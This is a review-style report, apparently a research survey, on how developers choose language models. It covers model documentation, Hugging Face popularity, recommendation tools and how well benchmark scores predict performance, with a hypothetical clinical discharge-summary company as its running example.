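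Recommendations from colleagues may matter more than any document. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, and seven named recommendations from peers as their main way of choosing a language model. One had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in the lab. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Those who used leaderboards treated them as a rough guide but distrusted the rankings. All eight were students or postdoctoral researchers, and some already knew the interviewer. A researcher who picks the wrong model for an experiment also usually has less to lose than a healthcare company does.

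A larger survey suggests that builders are fairly content with what makers disclose. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Of the 94 who built AI models or products, 53% said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of ordinary users. Those 94 include both people who develop AI and product teams that put it into their products, so the product teams could be much less satisfied than the combined figure suggests. Builders might also be satisfied with how much a maker discloses even if none of the scores relate to their product.

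### When a test result does not show what to fix

Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble turning the results of their own tests into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap. Sometimes the results were too vague to act on. A young Black woman told one team that its training chatbot seemed patronising, which the team had not noticed. The complaint was valid, but the team could not tell from it whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies.

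Even a precise score can have many possible causes. A product's output depends on the model, the wording of the prompt, the settings that control randomness, and often a search step that finds documents for the model to read. One practitioner asked, "Which dials do I change?" Another explained that a fault might come from a combination of six such parts, and that finding it could require a new set of tests.

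A third team measured groundedness, meaning whether the source documents support an answer, largely because its members objected to this measure least. When one of them asked what would happen if the score came out at 0.5, the best answer she got was that the team would watch for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The team had no requirement for the score to meet because it had never decided how much error it would tolerate. The discharge-summary company, by contrast, has decided that a single omitted medication change counts as a failure.

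The company would still have to find the cause. If a summary leaves out an instruction to stop taking a drug, the software may have cut off the end of the note, the prompt may have asked only for new medicines, or the model may have overlooked the line. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time and recording the date and the effect. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes using this approach on a chatbot, with the search settings chosen through controlled experiments before the model was chosen. It also warns that instructions tuned for one deployment may not help in another, and may even do harm. The company should therefore be wary of rejecting a model because it did badly with a prompt written for a different model.

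Model documentation can help with this kind of diagnosis if it includes the exact prompts and settings used to get a score, but few makers publish them. With those details, the company could repeat the maker's test. If it got a similar score but poor results on its own notes, it could rule out a faulty connection to the model and look at its prompt, its notes or the difference between the two tasks.

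### What users need and who should supply it

Several needs recur across these studies, and older research adds evidence on the need to know where models and data come from. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), based on interviews with 12 Hugging Face users, covers a model's lineage and the hardware it can run on. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that the documentation of public datasets was never enough for model teams to understand the data.

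Tang and colleagues asked writers who should be responsible for documentation, but van der Maden and colleagues did not report asking users the same question. For users, the last column is therefore an inference from what they try to find out.

| Information | Why users need it | What writers say or do | Who should supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on the user's own task | General benchmarks rarely cover it | Test for paying customers; tell others to check for themselves | Broad agreement on the user |
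| How often the model invents things, and what kind | One wrong word can reverse the meaning of a clinical report | Give a general warning, or put other measures first | Disagreement |
| Differences between groups of people | A team may not notice until someone complains | Point to the dataset or to unnamed third parties | Disagreement |
| Origin of the model and its data | Flaws carry over from one model to the next | Withhold details for legal or commercial reasons | Disagreement, though only the maker has the facts |
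| Conditions behind a score | Scores from different conditions are not comparable | Complain that rivals choose lenient scoring | Little dispute that it is the maker |
| Cost | A good model may be too expensive to run | Did not raise it | Researchers want it on leaderboards |

The cost row is needed because suppliers publish prices per token, and one model may use several times as many tokens as another to write a summary. The company can work out the cost of a finished summary from a small trial.

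The disagreement about invented content matters most for a medical product. A practitioner working on legal documents told van der Maden and colleagues that hallucinations were his employer's chief concern, but some documentation writers offer only a sentence warning that all such models hallucinate. If a maker measured once how often its model adds unsupported facts when it summarises a text, and published the method with the result, each customer would need to test only what is particular to its own documents. Otherwise, hundreds of customers may have to repeat the same basic test.

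The disagreement arises partly because writers picture different readers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) advise companies to decide first who a report is for and what decision it should inform, since benchmark results may help a customer but mean little to an investor. A developer who expects questions from hobbyists on Discord has little reason to write for a hospital supplier, even if the supplier downloads the same model.

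The interviews probably make both groups look more careful than they are. People who volunteer to discuss documentation are likely to take it more seriously than most, and van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed teams that had given up on formal testing. They also relied on what people said they did, without watching them work. Samples of 8 to 24 people can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is.

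None of these interview studies checked whether the models people chose worked. Seven of the eight researchers trusted their peers' recommendations, but nobody compared the recommended models with those the researchers would have found through a leaderboard or model card. There is also some reason to doubt the documents, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance makers claimed and what independent users got. Download records don't rely on self-report, and *Learning From the Best* (2026) finds that popular models have longer cards, but a download doesn't show that the model worked either.

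## Which documented details predict downloads and model recommendations

Popular models on Hugging Face tend to have longer cards with more code examples and links. Researchers have tested whether adding a card raises a model's downloads and built a tool that recommends models based partly on their documentation.

### What the cards of popular models contain

*Learning From the Best* collected data on about 2.67 million public models on 28 February 2026. It excluded models less than six months old, which had had little time to attract users, and very small ones, which often lacked model files. It then excluded models with fewer than two likes, which removed 93% of the remaining models and left 66,909. Even the least popular models in the study had therefore attracted some interest.

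For each model, the researchers' software recorded 31 features. Fourteen describe the card, such as its length and how many code blocks and links it has. Ten describe the model's files and declared data, including its size and whether the maker named any datasets or reported any results. Three concern the Hugging Face site, such as whether a live demo uses the model, and four are technical labels, such as the model's task. The researchers compared the top 10% of models by downloads over 30 days with the bottom 80%, leaving out the 10% in between so that the two groups would differ clearly. They repeated the comparison for likes.

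The researchers measured differences in counts with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly picked popular model has a higher count than a randomly picked unpopular one, minus the chance that it has a lower count. Cliff's delta runs from −1 to 1, and they called values between 0.147 and 0.33 small. For yes-or-no features they used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, and treated values below 0.1 as negligible.

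| Detail | Measure | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the card | Cliff's delta | 0.296 | 0.292 |
| Code blocks | Cliff's delta | 0.282 | 0.252 |
| Links to research papers | Cliff's delta | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| Links to GitHub, where developers share code | Cliff's delta | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Tables | Cliff's delta | 0.180 | 0.117 |
| A ready-made citation | Cramér's V | 0.183 | 0.152 |
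| Any declared dataset | Cramér's V | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |
| Any reported results | Cramér's V | Below 0.1 | Below 0.1 |

Popular models' cards typically had 451 words, compared with 234 for unpopular models. But when a popular model is paired with an unpopular one, the popular model has the longer card only about 65% of the time (delta = 0.296). None of the 31 features reached a medium effect size.

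Declared datasets and reported results would tell a developer the most about whether a model suits their purpose, but they barely distinguished the two groups. This may be partly because the software looked for them only in a card's structured metadata, the labelled entries that other programs can read. If a maker put test scores in a table in the text, the software recorded a table but no results. The most downloaded models did have more tables.

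The study also has no feature for sections on intended use or limitations, because recognising them requires some interpretation of the text. The researchers searched 18 popular cards for relevant keywords and found such content in 12, but they didn't search any unpopular cards for comparison, so the result can't show whether these sections are more common in popular cards. The 2022 audit found that the most downloaded models' cards had limitations sections more often, but it didn't separate the effect of these sections from that of a longer card or a better-known maker.

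### How well the features predict popularity together

The researchers also trained five kinds of classifier to tell popular models from unpopular ones, using the 26 features left after they removed five that largely duplicated others. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its AUC for downloads was 0.861.

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly picked popular model higher than a randomly picked unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Cliff's delta is based on the same kind of pairs, so AUC equals (delta + 1) / 2. Card length alone would therefore have an AUC of about 0.65, and the other features account for the rise to 0.861.

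The random forest is less useful than its AUC of 0.861 makes it seem. About 61% of the models it labelled popular were popular, and it found only 44% of all popular models. Leaving out the middle 10% also made the task easier. When the researchers counted only the top 5% as popular, AUC rose by between 0.024 and 0.040, even though the classifier's design was no better.

The classifier's performance also depended on the type of model it learned from. For language models, its AUC was 0.861 when it learned from other language models, but averaged 0.664 when it learned from another category, such as image or audio models. Developers therefore can't assume that the details associated with popular image models will also identify popular language models.

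To see which features the random forest relied on, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time among the models and measured how far AUC fell. Shuffling card length lowered AUC the most, by 0.035, followed by model size at 0.027, although model size considered alone barely differed between the two groups. The researchers advise model makers to write fuller cards with working code, but they don't claim that doing so causes downloads.

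### Adding cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues tested that claim with an experiment as part of their audit of 32,111 cards. They chose 42 models created in 2021 or 2022 that were among the 5,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote a detailed card for each model. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write.

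The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November 2022 and 16 the following week, and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As controls, they randomly sampled 92 similar models whose cards they did not change. They compared the change in downloads between the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences, which removes changes shared by both groups, such as a general rise in interest.

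| | Change in downloads with a new card | 95% confidence interval | Change among controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch, 26 models | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% | +2.4% |
| Second batch, 16 models | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% | No significant change |

The first batch shows no benefit. The average rise across all 42 models is about 12%, but nearly all of it comes from the 16 models in the second batch. The true effect in that batch could plausibly be anything from modest to very large.

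Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the controls went through the same holiday. Chance is at least as likely to explain the difference, since each batch had so few models. The researchers acknowledge the small sample and call for larger randomised studies. The audit's 2024 journal version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, no longer mentions the experiment in the abstract but still describes the effect as moderate.

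The experiment tested each new card as a whole, so it can't show whether readers responded to the code examples, the limitations or simply the sight of a finished page. It also didn't measure whether the people who downloaded the models found them suitable. A good limitations section should sometimes reduce downloads by warning off people whose task the model can't do.

### How HugSelect recommends models

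Some developers want a recommendation instead of a list to search. In *HugSelect*, Joonbakhsh, Adalı and colleagues (2026) built a tool that takes a request in ordinary language and uses three kinds of information to rank models from a database of 71,274 on Hugging Face.

The simplest kind of information is metadata, such as the licence, size and number of downloads. The second kind is functional features, which describe what a model can do. Software extracts technical phrases from each model's card and groups them by the type of data the model handles, its task and its family, such as LLaMA or BERT. In a check against features that a human expert had confirmed, about 75% of the extracted phrases were correct, and the software found about 87% of the phrases it should have. Its mistakes included treating the name of a training dataset as an ability.

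The third kind is opinion, which the tool gathers from comments about each model on Hugging Face, Reddit and Stack Overflow. It discards neutral comments and sorts the rest by topic, such as reliability or efficiency. A model's score on a topic is the share of its comments that are positive, so 8 positive and 2 negative comments on efficiency give 0.8. A model with fewer than three comments on a topic gets no score for it. The tool identified a comment's topic correctly 84% of the time, but correctly judged whether a comment was positive, negative or neutral only 70% of the time.

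A language model turns a developer's request into a list of criteria and assigns them weights that add up to 1. The tool scores every candidate from 0 to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results. Joonbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a team that wants a model to answer clinical questions. The criteria and weights below are theirs, but the two models are invented.

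| Criterion | Weight | Model A: score | Model A: points | Model B: score | Model B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Permissive licence | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Comes in the required file format | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Efficient, according to users | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
| Reliable, according to users | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.135 |
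| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.91** | | **0.77** |

Model A ranks first because it comes in the right format. The developer can see this, and could reverse the order by dropping the format criterion if they decide the file is easy to convert. A chatbot's recommendation rarely comes with such clear reasons. But none of the five criteria measures whether the model answers clinical questions correctly. The closest is reliability, which depends on comments such as a complaint that a model would not run.

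The company that wants plain summaries of discharge notes would face the same problem. HugSelect could find text-generating models with a suitable licence and size, and perhaps some whose cards mention medicine or Spanish. It could not identify which of them omits the fewest medication changes unless someone had measured those omissions and put the results on a card.

### What the 44 test scenarios measured

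To test the tool, Joonbakhsh and colleagues collected 44 published studies in which researchers had picked a Hugging Face model for a stated task, then gave HugSelect each task. In 61% of the scenarios, its ten recommendations included the model the researchers had used. In 91%, they included at least one model from the right family.

Four commercial chatbots received the same scenarios. Claude did slightly better, with 64% for the exact model and 93% for the family. The only statistically significant difference was HugSelect's lead over Gemini on exact models. The versions were old, such as Claude 3 Opus and a chatbot based on GPT-4, so the comparison is weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

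The researchers then removed parts of the tool to see which mattered.

| Version of HugSelect | Scenarios with the exact model in the top ten | Scenarios with the right family in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61% | 91% |
| Without functional features | 23% | 80% |
| Without users' opinions | 41% | 77% |
| Without either | 9% | 73% |

Functional features mattered most for finding the exact model. Without them, the tool found it in about 10 scenarios instead of 27. This suggests that a clear description of what a model does helps a search tool more than its licence or size. The evidence is much weaker for finding the right model family. Removing only the functional features or only the metadata made no statistically significant difference, and the tool found the right family in 73% of scenarios using metadata alone.

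The reference answers are the models that researchers chose, and nobody tested whether other models would have worked better. Joonbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the answers a proxy. A research team may have picked a model because a colleague recommended it, as most of the researchers Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed did. The evaluation would then count HugSelect as correct only if it recommended the same model, even if another was better.

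Some of the tool's success may also come from picking up on which models are well known. It uses download counts to break ties, and only models that people discuss get opinion scores. If researchers tend to pick well-known models, this information will help predict their choices even if the opinions themselves are worthless.

### Why popularity and fitness differ

A model that many people have downloaded or endorsed may still not meet a particular developer's requirements. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam et al., 2025) measured the popularity and performance of 500 much-downloaded models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people also checked each model's card for 39 pieces of information.

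The researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between the completeness of a model's card and its downloads was 0.62. The correlation between completeness and performance ranged from 0.02 to 0.23 across three collections of text. Card completeness was a fairly good indicator of a model's popularity but a poor indicator of how well it worked on these tests.

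Downloads did not predict performance much better, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.27. But such figures need care, as one of the paper's examples shows. The 12th most downloaded model, german-sentiment-bert, ranked 266th on a set of tweets, which Kadasi and colleagues treat as a sign of poor quality. The tweets were in English, so the low rank shows mainly that the model was wrong for that test. It may still work very well for the people who download it.

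A model can be popular, or have a complete card, for reasons that don't make it any better for a given job. For example, popularity can lead to a more complete card, because a maker whose model has thousands of users gets questions from them and has a reason to add examples. *Learning From the Best* recorded cards and downloads at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Kadasi and colleagues think each may influence the other.

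Hugging Face also lets users sort models by downloads or likes, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out. Models near the top of the list get more attention and therefore more downloads, which keeps them there. As a result, a model that became popular early can stay ranked above a better one released later.

Many downloads are automated and don't reflect a person's choice. A company's server that restarts 50 times a day and fetches a model each time would add 1,500 downloads a month. The results of *Learning From the Best* barely changed when the researchers removed the 1% of models with the most downloads, so a few extreme cases don't explain the findings. Automated downloads could still affect the other 99%.

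Money and reputation may affect downloads most. According to the journal version of the 2022 audit, organisations wrote more complete cards than individuals did, including on limitations. A large company can pay people to write documentation, and its famous name and means to train a good model can attract users. Its models could therefore have both more complete cards and more downloads, even if nobody read the cards.

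### Popular models against the alternatives

Popularity is still a partial guide to quality. In *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) tested more than 2,000 versions of four well-known open-weight models on maths, coding and general knowledge questions. Most versions were poor or broken. Among 617 versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the best official release ranked about 41st, far above the middling rank expected of a random pick. A developer with no time to test models would therefore do reasonably well with the official one.

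Developers who can run their own tests have good reason to look beyond the popular models. In all four groups, less popular versions beat the popular ones on every type of question, sometimes by a wide margin. On school maths problems, the best version of Llama scored 96.0%, compared with 83.2% for the popular choice. Some of the smaller gains, such as one of 1.1 points, may be luck, because the researchers picked the best of several hundred models on about 500 questions.

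Few of these better models had useful performance information on their cards. Of the study's 24 winners, one for each group and type of question, 19 had no performance information and another three had only results on unrelated tasks. One of the two useful cards was for the Llama version that did so well at maths. The chipmaker Nvidia released that model and reported its score on the same benchmark, so a developer who needed a model for maths could have found it by reading cards, but not by sorting by downloads.

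Kahana and colleagues also found a way to search for the best models using an average of 50 questions per model. They gave every model 30 questions, kept the best 100, and gave the remaining models more and more questions in later rounds. This typically found one of the best three or four models. The discharge-summary company could narrow down its candidates in the same way, but it would need many more notes to detect rare errors. A model that omits a medication change in 2% of summaries has a 55% chance of making no such omission in 30 summaries.

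### A study that would separate them

To find out whether documentation attracts users, researchers would need to run a larger version of the 42-card experiment, with models assigned to the new cards at random. Some models would get only code examples, others only test results or limitations, and others a full card, to separate the effects of each section. If downloads vary as much as they did in the second batch, narrowing the uncertainty from about ±18 percentage points to ±5 would take roughly 220 models for each type of card. At 40 minutes a card, writing each set would take about 150 hours. Counting distinct users as well would limit the influence of automated downloads.

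To test whether documentation leads developers to models that suit their needs, researchers would have to measure something other than downloads or recommendations. They could give developers the same 20 candidate models and a written requirement, such as the discharge-summary company's. They would randomly vary which sections of the cards each developer sees and whether download counts are visible. After the developers had chosen, the researchers would run all 20 models on notes that neither the developers nor the models' makers had seen.

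Each developer's result would be the performance gap between the model they chose and the best one available. If the best model omitted a medication change in 1% of summaries and the chosen one did so in 4%, the gap would be 3 percentage points. A section of the card that reliably reduced this gap would be useful for choosing a model, even if it had no effect on downloads. Comparing developers who saw the download counts with those who didn't would show whether knowing a model's popularity led to better or worse choices.

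## How well benchmark scores predict performance on another task

Developers who consult benchmark scores use them mostly to decide which models to try. Recent studies support this use when the models differ widely in ability, but the evidence is much weaker for choosing between two models a few points apart. Nearly all of the evidence concerns how well scores predict scores on other benchmarks, not results in a finished product.

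### Predictive validity and construct validity

Predictive validity is how well a score on one test predicts performance on another task that matters. Construct validity is whether a test measures the ability it names. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity. For example, a Spanish vocabulary quiz might rank models in roughly the right order for summarising hospital notes because larger models tend to do better at both, even though the quiz doesn't test summarisation.

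Psychologists can't observe a personality trait directly, so they infer it from survey answers and have to check that the survey measures the trait, a property called construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to language models and identifies model size as a confounder. Size affects benchmark scores so strongly that statistical methods meant to find the abilities behind the scores often measure size instead. A high score for "mathematical reasoning" may therefore mostly reflect the model's size.

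*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) breaks the step from a score to a decision into smaller inferences, each with its own conditions. The table applies four of these inferences to the company that wants plain summaries of discharge notes.

| Inference | What the company would be assuming | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new questions of the same kind | The model saw the questions in training, or there were too few of them |
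| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of the same task | Other tests use different notes or another scoring rule |
| Conceptualisation | The tests capture what people mean by the task | A multiple-choice medical exam involves no writing |
| Decision | Choosing a model by this score serves the product's purpose and every group of patients | The score treats an omitted medicine and a clumsy sentence as equally bad |

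Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to measure progress in computer vision. When another team rebuilt the test set using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections gave similar results. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much better for predicting which model will be more accurate on other images than for predicting how accurate it will be. A ranking is therefore not enough for a company that needs a model to meet a fixed standard, since the best of ten models may still omit medication changes.

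ImageNet's scoring rule also weakened its construct validity, because it counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses. A model that offered "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer would have received full marks.

Even the order of models on a single test can depend partly on luck. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a 2017 contest in which researchers entered 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. When the organisers resampled the test data, a different model was best at predicting school grades more than half the time.

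### Commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested predictive validity directly. They ran four well-known tests of common sense on 23 open-weight models from six families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. WinoGrande covers what ambiguous words refer to, HellaSwag how everyday scenes are likely to continue, Social IQA people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA the use of objects. They also ran a revised version of each test, which they or other teams had made to fix known flaws.

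The same models then attempted eight tasks that depend on unstated background knowledge. False Beliefs, for instance, requires a model to identify what a person wrongly believes, and TRIP requires it to track how a series of actions affects physical objects.

For accuracy, the benchmarks' rank correlations with the eight tasks averaged between 0.25 and 0.38. A model's rank differed by about six places on average between a benchmark and a task. Ordering the 23 models at random would give an average difference of 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted rank only modestly better than chance.

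The correlations behind these averages differ greatly between tasks. WinoGrande's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.88. On Implicature, which tests whether a model understands what a speaker suggests without saying it, several correlations were negative when the scoring gave each type of answer equal weight, meaning that models with higher "common sense" scores tended to do worse.

Some of the positive correlations could exist only because strong models do well at everything. Gevers and Daelemans therefore controlled for model size, model family and scores on three unrelated tests, which covered grammar, mathematics and logic, and graduate-level science. None of the remaining correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. But with 23 models and so many controls, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect, and the correlation between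 HellaSwag and TRIP remained large, so the result doesn't prove that the benchmarks measured only general ability.

The results were more encouraging in a more practical test, in which the researchers fitted a formula to five of the model families and used it to predict the sixth family's scores. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average score, and negative for worse ones. Adding commonsense scores to model size and the unrelated tests raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP. R² reached only 0.24 for Presupposition, a test of what a sentence takes for granted. For recognising sarcasm and a speaker's emotions, every version of the formula was less accurate than simply predicting the average score.

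Commonsense scores therefore remained clearly predictive for two of the eight tasks. The formula combined the benchmarks into a single score, so the result doesn't show which of them were predictive. Gevers and Daelemans tentatively suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict because they resemble the benchmarks in content and format.

A benchmark's name was a poor guide to which tasks its scores would predict. Overall, tests and tasks in the same category, such as social or physical reasoning, correlated less strongly than those in different categories. Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors. The reworded WinoGrande had a correlation of only 0.35 with False Beliefs, and the other revised tests predicted about as well as the originals.

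Small tests may explain some of the weak results. The emotion task had 31 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, enough to change the ranking of similar models. The models also date from 2022 to 2024, and the researchers scored each one by the probability it gave to each listed answer. Benchmarks could be better or worse at predicting how well current models write summaries.

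### What a five-point lead is worth

Suppose model A scores 5 points higher than model B on a benchmark, and a developer wants to know which model will do better on a new task. Across many models, scores on the benchmark and on the new task each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between them is 0.8, which is high. Assume that the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed.

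The expected gap on the new task is 0.8 × 5, or 4 points. The part of each model's new score that the benchmark doesn't explain has a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 6 points. The gap between two models includes the unexplained part of both scores, so its standard deviation is 6 × √2, or about 8.5 points. Model A therefore comes out ahead about 68% of the time, and a developer who picks it will be wrong almost one time in three.

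| Correlation between the tasks | Order holds with a 2-point lead | Order holds with a 5-point lead | Order holds with a 10-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 57% | 68% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 77% | 93% |

Gevers and Daelemans found average correlations close to 0.35 for several of their benchmarks. At that level, a model with a 5-point lead on a benchmark is only slightly more likely than not to do better on another task.

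A high correlation can also mislead a developer who has already made a shortlist. Researchers usually calculate correlations across weak and strong models together. Shortlisted models have similar benchmark scores, but the errors in predicting their performance are as large as for the full set, so the correlation among them is lower. In the example, the correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.37 if the shortlisted models' scores have a standard deviation of only 3 points.

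### Filling in missing scores from known ones

A developer can reduce these errors by using many benchmarks instead of one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, as of May 2026. They found scores for only 23% of the possible combinations. Their method, BenchPress, estimates the rest in four steps:

1. It converts each percentage score *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). On this scale, a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%, because it halves the number of errors.
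2. It rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread.
3. It predicts a missing score by starting from the overall average, adjusting for how strong the model is and how hard the benchmark is, and adding a correction. To get the correction, it gives each model and each benchmark two numbers, multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. It chooses the numbers that best fit the known scores, with a penalty for extreme values.
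4. It converts the prediction back to a percentage.

Two numbers per model are enough because benchmarks overlap so much. In the researchers' analysis, the main pattern in the scores was general capability. The next pattern separated strength in coding and long documents from strength in web search and competition mathematics.

To test BenchPress, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and used it to predict them, with a median error of 4.6 points. They also gave GPT-5.5 the same task, along with the scores of five similar models. Its median error was 4.7 points when the names of the models and benchmarks were hidden and 3.5 when they were shown. The error may have been lower with names because some of the published results were in GPT-5.5's training data.

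BenchPress put pairs of models in the right order 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their real scores differed by at least 5 points. These rates are not directly comparable with the 68% in the worked example, because BenchPress had many scores for each model and its pairs included some of the weakest models alongside the strongest. A developer also can't know in advance whether two models differ by 5 points on the benchmark being predicted, and so whether the 92% applies.

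Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for a small set of benchmarks that could predict scores on the rest. With five (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), the median error was 3.9 points. This understates the error, because they chose the five using the same scores they then predicted, and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error.

The results for newly released models also count known scores as perfect predictions, which lowers the median error. It fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But if a model has 25 published scores and ten are known, the median is only the third smallest of the 15 errors on hidden scores. The 4.6 points from the main test is a fairer estimate because it covers only hidden scores.

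Any such set of benchmarks also goes out of date. GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, was the first choice in every set the researchers built from the May data. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, dropped it from its main index because the leading models were scoring close to the maximum.

### Predicting a score from a description of the task

BenchPress can predict scores only on benchmarks on which other models have already been tested. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model could predict a score from a written description alone. They gathered 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, their software found the paper that reported it and the paper that introduced the dataset. From these, a language model described the task, data, scoring rule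 and prompting method, leaving out the dataset's name and all results. Another model read the description, gave brief reasons and predicted a score from 0 to 100.

The best predictor, GPT-5, had an average error of 14.8 points on results from 2025, compared with 23.0 for always predicting the average score and 21.2 for a method that relied on the most similar descriptions. In a small trial on a set of questions, seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points, only slightly better than the 21.7 from predicting the average. This suggests that a developer's guess about an untested task isn't very useful either.

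A prediction with an error of about 15 points is too imprecise to show whether a product will meet a requirement, but it could still warn a developer that a task is likely to be hard. GPT-5 was also well above chance at predicting which of two parts of a dataset would produce the lower score. The study can't show whether the method helps developers choose a model, because it covered only predictions of GPT-4's and GPT-4o's scores.

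Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy and found that in 32 of them, the predictor had underestimated how mistakes add up over several steps. The discharge-summary company could easily make the same misjudgment. If a model reports each medication change correctly 99% of the time and a note contains ten changes, it will get all ten right only about 90% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

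### Predicting 112 tasks from 16 questions

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, argue that a set of tests is good if it predicts performance on tasks outside the set at low cost. They collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their method builds on item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who have answered different questions. In its basic form, the chance of a correct answer is

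1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. When ability is 2 units higher and *a* is 1, it is 88%.

Krumdick and colleagues describe each model by a general ability and a few narrower ones. They estimate the properties of every question from the answers of 55 models. After a new model answers each question, the software updates its estimate of the model's abilities and selects the next question to minimize the uncertainty of its predictions. After 16 questions, the software predicted the new model's accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

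Choosing the questions carefully saved a lot of computing. To reach the same accuracy, random selection needed almost 400,000 tokens, the researchers' method needed 141,000, and a version that also considered how much computing each question required needed 22,000. But when data was plentiful, with 1,024 questions, a simple regression fitted separately to each task was more accurate.

The method has a serious drawback for a company with its own task. The software estimated how difficult the questions in the 112 tasks were from the 55 models' answers to all of them. The discharge-summary company would have to run dozens of models on its own notes before it could use the method to avoid testing another.

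Breaking scores down by skill might make predictions more useful for a particular product. In *Beyond Scores* (2026), Zhang, Gong and colleagues divided mathematical ability into 35 skills, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving, and used a related method to estimate 41 models' strength in each. They used estimates from one benchmark to predict which questions a model would get right on another, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.86. Their estimates were unreliable for skills with fewer than ten questions, so a benchmark would need a fair number of questions on medication changes for estimates of that skill to be reliable.

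### Predicting results in a real product

The three main prediction methods suit different situations.

| Method | What the developer needs | Error | Comparison | Must other models have taken the target test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos: known scores | Some of the model's scores on other benchmarks | 4.6 points (median) | 4.7 for GPT-5.5 without names | Yes, at least 8 in their data |
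| Park and colleagues: description | A written account of the task | 14.8 points (average) | 23.0 for predicting the average | No |
| Krumdick and colleagues: 16 questions | The model's answers to selected questions | Under 7 points (average) | Almost three times as many tokens with random questions | Yes, 55 in their data |

The error for known scores is a median, and the average would be higher because large misses affect it more. The two more accurate methods both need other models' results on the target test. A private test on a company's own notes has no such results, and the only method that works without them has an error of about 15 points.

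All three methods predict benchmark scores, but a product adds its own instructions and filters, and its users send inputs that no benchmark contains. Its success may also depend on avoiding rare errors that barely affect an average score. Suppose a method predicts that a model will produce complete summaries for 97% of notes. With an error of up to 4.6 points in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 92% to 100%, so the model might omit something from as many as one note in 13, or from none.

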